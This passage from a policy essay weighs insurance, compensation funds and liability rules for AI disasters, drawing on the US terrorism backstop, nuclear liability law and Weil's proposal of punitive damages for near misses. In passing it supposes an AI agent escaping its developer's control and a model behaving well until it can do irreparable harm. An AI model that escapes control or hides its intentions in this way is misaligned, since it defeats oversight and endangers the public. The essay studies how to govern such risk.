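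The programme has worked well as a way to keep terrorism insurance on sale. The U.S. Treasury reports that about 75 per cent of eligible policies now include some terrorism cover, excluding workers' compensation insurance, which must always include it. But the programme has never had to pay a claim, according to its House sponsor, quoted in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026), so it is untested, like the upper layers of the nuclear pool.

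Most AI disasters would not qualify, because the law requires that the damage occur in the United States, with narrow exceptions, and that someone meant to coerce the population or influence the government. A terrorist attack on a power grid using AI might meet this test, but damage by an agent that escaped its developer's control would not. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that most cyber incidents at American companies probably do not count as terrorism either, and that private reinsurers cannot fill the gap. It recommended a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk. An AI backstop would likewise need its own definition of a covered event, one that does not depend on intent.

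It would also need to outlast changes in Congress. The terrorism programme began as a three-year measure. Congress has renewed it four times, and it is due to expire on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two versions differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Insurers worry about expiry dates well in advance because they sell policies that run past them. A lapse would matter more for AI if developers could not legally train a model without insurance.

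### Estimating a disaster with no precedent

In an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors recommend copying the terrorism programme's yearly scenario exercise for AI, rather than its payments. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Because it can compel companies to answer, it includes far more of them than a voluntary exercise could.

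Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the main obstacle to insuring AI is the lack of past disasters to learn from. They say analysts have not even listed most of the disasters that could happen, let alone estimated their probabilities. They blame this partly on the "Lucretius problem", people's tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Writing scenarios forces people to consider events that have never happened, and may suggest precautions even if the cost estimates are poor.

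To set a premium, however, an insurer needs a probability as well as a cost. The essay cites a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that caused more than $240 billion of losses. The expected annual loss is $240 million if such an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, but $2.4 million if the chance is 1 in 100,000. The exercise might narrow the $240 billion estimate without establishing the probability needed to set the premium.

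Except in 2020, the Treasury has also not asked insurers about liability claims in the terrorism exercise, because it is hard to predict whom victims would sue after an attack by somebody else. An AI fund would need that information most, since the developer's liability is the central question for AI. Uninsured deaths and losses would not appear in the totals either. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that AI disasters could be global and set off one another, so an AI exercise might have to be much larger than the current one. It would still be worth trying at this price, because even a rough estimate could show that a proposed pool was ten times too small.

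### Victims outside the payer's country

Suppose a hospital in Kenya uses an American company's model to recommend drug doses, and a fault in the model kills 40 patients. The families could sue the hospital, but it might be unable to pay. They could sue the developer in Kenya, then ask an American court to enforce the judgment. Or they could sue the developer in the United States, where the judge might send the case to Kenya as the more convenient place to hear it. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, American courts sent the victims' claims against Union Carbide to India, where the government settled them for $470 million.

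A national compensation fund might not help people injured in other countries. If Congress created an AI fund, the fund might pay only for injuries in the United States while charging developers a levy on their worldwide sales. A developer that earned half its revenue abroad would then raise half its contributions from customers who could not claim.

Tran shows that victims of the same fault may face different standards of proof and receive very different sums, because courts often apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. Insurance does not solve this. The countries that adopt foreign AI systems often have weak insurance markets and few officials who can audit a model, so some of the people most exposed to a faulty system have the least protection.

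*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* borrows four possible principles from other fields for dealing with such losses: strict liability, collective compensation funds, channelling liability to one party, and international pooling of risk. It does not design an institution to apply them. Strict liability may discourage useful products, a collective fund needs someone to finance it, and channelling could bankrupt a small company if the law picked the wrong party. Nuclear law channels liability to the operator, which is usually a large utility, but in AI the company closest to the victim may be a start-up in a poor country that has adapted someone else's model.

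International pooling raises the question of why careful countries should pay for careless ones. The nuclear conventions had to settle similar disputes. Tran points out that a high minimum insurance requirement can exclude poorer countries, while letting each country set its own minimum gives victims unequal protection. State backing could also start a race to the bottom, with governments bearing the losses and private companies keeping the profits. Tran finds state funding easier to defend where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

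An AI scheme has one advantage over a general treaty on technology accidents: the most capable developers are based in very few countries, so those countries could collect most of the money without waiting for others to join. The United States could require its developers' insurance to pay foreign victims on the same terms as Americans, much as the nuclear conventions forbid discrimination by nationality. Congress would have to accept higher premiums to benefit foreigners who cannot vote in its elections, and American companies would complain that their Chinese competitors did not pay those premiums.

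Agreement with China looks distant. According to Common Dreams, President Trump agreed in September 2026 only to a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and said of cooperation, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The channel might help the two governments contain an accident, but it would not determine who pays for the damage.

### When nobody is left to claim

Money cannot compensate a dead person. When the September 11th fund paid for a death, the money replaced income that relatives had lost and included a sum for their grief. The law accepts paying relatives instead, partly because they need the money and partly because making the injurer pay should prevent other deaths. If a disaster killed everyone, there would be no relatives to compensate, no court to order payment and no company to pay.

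Liability therefore gives a developer no extra reason to avoid the worst outcome. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. A developer that could pay the $10 billion faces expected damages of $10 million. A precaution that removed only the risk of extinction would not reduce that figure. The developer's managers would still want to stay alive, but they might accept a small risk to themselves in return for a large profit without giving proper weight to everyone else's lives.

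In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why a society should forbid people to violate one another's rights if they pay full compensation afterwards. Part of his answer was that people would fear injuries such as a broken arm even if they knew they would be paid, and those who were never injured would receive nothing for their fear. He also objected that compensation which only restores the victim's position leaves the injurer with all the gains, whereas a victim who could refuse in advance might have bargained for a share.

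Both points apply to AI, though the second is weaker because users share many of the benefits. A fund would pay people whom AI had injured, but not the much larger number who had lived with the danger. Nozick did not think society should ban every activity that might kill someone, since that would rule out driving. He would allow people to prohibit some risky activities if they compensated those whom the ban put at a serious disadvantage. He gave no exact rule for which risks are too great. But an injurer could not pay for extinction, so it is hard to see how a promise of compensation could make that risk acceptable.

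### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making developers pay for such risks while there are still people alive to compensate. Trout names his 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, as the one exception to a general neglect of catastrophic losses in earlier liability research. Weil would let courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe.

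Let p be the chance of the modest accident, q the chance of the catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. The developer will face the full expected cost of the catastrophe if the punitive damages D satisfy:

D = qL / p

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a loss courts value at $20 trillion. If the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 and that of the modest accident is 1 in 100, the punitive damages for the accident should be $20 billion. The developer then expects to pay $200 million in punitive damages, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe. A $50 million precaution that halved the risk of catastrophe would save the developer $100 million in expected damages, so it would be worth taking.

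Trout's Critical AI Occurrence also covers events that could easily have been catastrophic, but his rule makes the developer pay only for the harm that happened. Weil's approach also makes the developer pay for the risk it took.

The hardest part is estimating q. If experts disagree by a factor of 100, one court could award $2 billion and another $200 billion for the same accident. The problem is worse for extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at $2 million each gives a loss of $16 quadrillion, so even a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would justify damages of $160 billion after a modest accident that had a 1 in 100 chance of happening. That figure does not count future generations. An award this large could bankrupt many developers, which would bring back the problem of defendants who cannot pay. Insurance might not help, because several American states forbid insuring against punitive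 damages.

American courts would also have to change their practice. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. If the modest accident cost $2 million, Weil's award would be 10,000 times as large. But the Court has sometimes considered the harm that might have happened, and in 1993 upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss. Legislation could remove the need to prove recklessness but could not override the constitutional limit.

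Weil's approach also works only if a warning accident happens and somebody sues over it. There may be no warning, because a model might behave well until it was capable of doing irreparable harm. Hugging Face, which suffered the kind of incident that might qualify, chose not to sue. A public body could bring the case instead, with the money going to a compensation fund or safety research. But heavy penalties for near misses would give developers a strong reason to hide them, so companies would also need a legal duty to report incidents, and staff who reported them would need protection.

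Trout's fee would apply to each training run, without waiting for an accident. Setting it would still require estimating the same unknown probability, but experts could do that in advance and revise their estimate as they learned more, whereas a jury would have to make its estimate after seeing one frightening event.

### Preventing harm that a fund could not repay

The opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that money can make up for harm afterwards. It says money cannot do this for an existential disaster, so only regulation in advance will work. It calls for licences, independent testing and a legal power to halt development. Kierans and colleagues similarly point out that capping the nuclear industry's liability does not limit the danger.

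A pool might still prevent some disasters that it could never pay for. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules. The nuclear industry offers some support for this, because INPO, the owners' inspection body, has put pressure on a utility without having the money to pay for a meltdown. When INPO found that the utility was ignoring its warnings, it took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

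An insurer's interest in prevention is limited by what it stands to lose. If it has sold a $2 billion policy, halving a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of disaster is worth $1 million a year to it, whether the disaster would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion. For society, halving the risk of the $2 trillion disaster is worth $1 billion a year. Insurers will therefore do most to prevent catastrophes that have the same causes as smaller accidents. For example, better protection against the theft of a model could reduce the risk of both ordinary cybercrime and a terrorist attack. An insurer would have much less reason to study a danger that could only appear as a catastrophe.

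Trout also says that raising the liability cap far above $200 billion would probably make developers do less rather than take more care, and he treats this as a reason to have a cap. But if training the model is itself dangerous, safety might require fewer training runs, and a cap would remove some of the pressure to slow down.

Common Dreams wants Congress to require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms" as conditions of a licence, alongside the power to stop training or deployment. This would make a pool's inspections much more useful, because an inspector who found a dangerous model could take the evidence to a regulator able to halt it, instead of relying on the threat of a higher premium.
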